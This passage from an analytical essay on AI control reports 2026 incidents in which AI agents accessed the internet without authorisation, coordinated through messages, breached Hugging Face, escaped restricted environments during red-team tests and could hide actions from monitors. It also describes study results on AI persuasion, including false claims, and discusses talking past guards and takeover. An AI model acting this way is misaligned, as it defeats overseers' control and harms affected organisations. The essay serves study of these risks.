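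People were slow to respond despite warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents.

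IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, an average of two or three a minute, day and night. Overseers who rely on reading the record afterwards can already fall behind, even when the gap in speed is far smaller than Vinge's factor of a million.

Agar expected developers to learn from early failures that were visible and survivable. These failures were survivable, and the companies changed their practices, but some of the failures stayed hidden for months. AISI adds that in several of its cases only alert individuals prevented a worse result, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

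Nobody can yet say how often limits fail. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, while one in 12 of AISI's runs involved an unauthorised action. The difference is probably due in large part to the task and how much freedom the agents had. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These totals count different things, and a failure rate can't be calculated from them without the number of tasks that went as intended.

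People can also mistake ordinary technical problems for rogue AI. In November the US Secretary of Homeland Security passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be behind a series of outages. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the explanations so far are a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

### Whether an AI could talk its way out

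The agent that pressured the software maintainer tried to talk its way past a human gatekeeper and failed. That is only one case, and the AI-box games had too few players, all volunteers, to show how often such attempts would succeed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

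In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The experimenters did not tell them whether the persuader was human or an AI. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, up to £1,000 for the expert groups. The comparison was a neutral chat about another subject.

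| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In a like-for-like comparison, this coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the experimenters held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better or worse than the coached debaters.

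The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart. In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

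Unlike a guard, these participants had no instructions to resist, and little depended on their answers, while a guard would know that releasing the AI could be disastrous. Moving someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is also far less than getting them to break a rule. Still, 48% of the people who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, and a confined AI might have months to work on its guards instead of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI could sway the people who audit it, but did not test this.

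The results suggest that a channel restricted to short, slow messages would be safer because the AI would be less persuasive, though it might still argue as well as a champion debater. The restriction would also limit how much the AI could tell its keepers. A waiting period might help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. Keepers who had to confirm a decision to release the AI several months later might therefore change their minds, provided the AI could not talk to them in the meantime. Nobody measured how much of the effect remains after a day or a week.

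### Why the holders might let go

Rogers proposed hard limits on an AI's resources in 2000, but in *Re: AI timeframes* (2004) doubted that competition would allow them to last. Rogers compared AI to money, which has no value unless you use it. A stronger AI is worth more, so the owner and every rival have a reason to strengthen theirs. An owner who goes slowly and keeps the project secret will be overtaken, while one who goes as fast as possible will stay ahead but soon have an AI too strong to control. Rogers expected the owner to lose control before long either way, with almost the same result on average.

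Rogers's argument relies on his belief that AI would be cheap to build and easy to steal, so that a new rival could always appear. Leading models are so expensive that only a few companies can build them, and a few companies can watch one another and agree to slow down more easily than hundreds could. This advantage may not last, because OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Rogers also gave no weight to what the slower owner could do with the extra time. If a two-year delay produced a reliable way to control the AI, the two strategies would have different results.

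The incidents of 2026 partly support Tymes's prediction that developers would leave the rule against harm out of systems whose jobs seemed harmless. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and it ran those tests without its usual filters and monitoring. But the testers removed the filters to measure what the underlying model could do, whereas Tymes had supposed the reason would be cost. The incidents also don't show that the market rewards developers for dropping limits, because these less restricted systems were never on sale.

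### Pledges and pauses

Competition had a clearer effect on one company's promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy resembles Rogers's dilemma, because the company would slow down only if no competitor were close enough to overtake it.

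OpenAI kept a similar promise that August. Its safety policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out such a level in the cyber abilities of its unreleased model Astra, and that it stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It then paused part of its training for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the first time it had paused any development over safety. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August.

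That month, by contrast, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave each a reason to keep releasing models. OpenAI paused despite this commercial pressure.

OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. This pause covered training of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing the flaws they had used.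 Three weeks later, two independent safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Losing a release probably costs more than a short break in training, because customers can go to a competitor.

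The two training pauses total 25 days. They show that a leading company will accept some delay soon after a public failure, but they are a weak test of Rogers's argument because a company with a lead of a few months would still be ahead after both. A pause long enough for a rival to overtake would be a stronger test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development and more cooperation, warning that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would have to fear being overtaken by the others, though each would still have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

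### A voluntary accord and a lawsuit

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on controlling advanced AI. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no government agency in charge.

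CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies set deadlines for their earlier promises. They agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by the end of the year, and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees review compliance by then. An auditor can find faults that a company has missed, but under the accord nobody can make the company correct them.

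California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet examined the claims. The state wants an order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged danger, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to about $400,000. That is far too little to change how a large company behaves, so the order could matter much more.

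Liability could also weaken the process that Tymes described, because constraining an AI may save its owner money if the owner has to pay for the harm the AI does. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, Schneier applies to AI the rule for dog owners, who are responsible when their dogs bite and cannot excuse themselves by saying that the dog "went rogue". The rule works for dogs because an owner can usually afford the damage. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit would be least effective against the worst risks.

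### Who holds the leash

A few companies, and the governments with power over them, control the leading models, though those who ask whether "people" can control AI often write as if humanity held the leash together. A perfect leash would not reduce this concentration of control and could make it worse, because whoever held it could use a superintelligence that nobody else could match.

Persuasion is an example that does not require superintelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that even if both sides in a political contest use the same AI and have equal access to it, its supplier can still influence the result by deciding which positions it will argue for.

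Sparrow's objection to a kind but unchecked AI applies here too. People who depended on the goodwill of a company with an obedient superintelligence would be no freer than people who depended on the superintelligence itself. They might even be worse off than under a human tyrant, because a tyrant needs soldiers and officials who can refuse an order, and a machine built only to obey would not refuse. Altamira's rule against harming any human would give some protection if the owner could not remove it, because it binds the owner as well as the AI.

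Spreading control among more companies and countries would reduce the power of each, but it would also bring back the race that Rogers described and give AIs more places to escape from. Giving control to a single government would avoid the race but concentrate enormous power in that government. Citizens can vote out an elected government, but one with its own superintelligence might be able to prevent that.

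A less drastic approach leaves the companies in charge and has others check them. The difficulty is that real authority goes to those with the information, as Aghion and Tirole found inside organisations. A government may have the formal right to stop a training run, but if it knows only what the company reports, the company will largely decide whether the government ever uses that right. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was also limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although its agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May.
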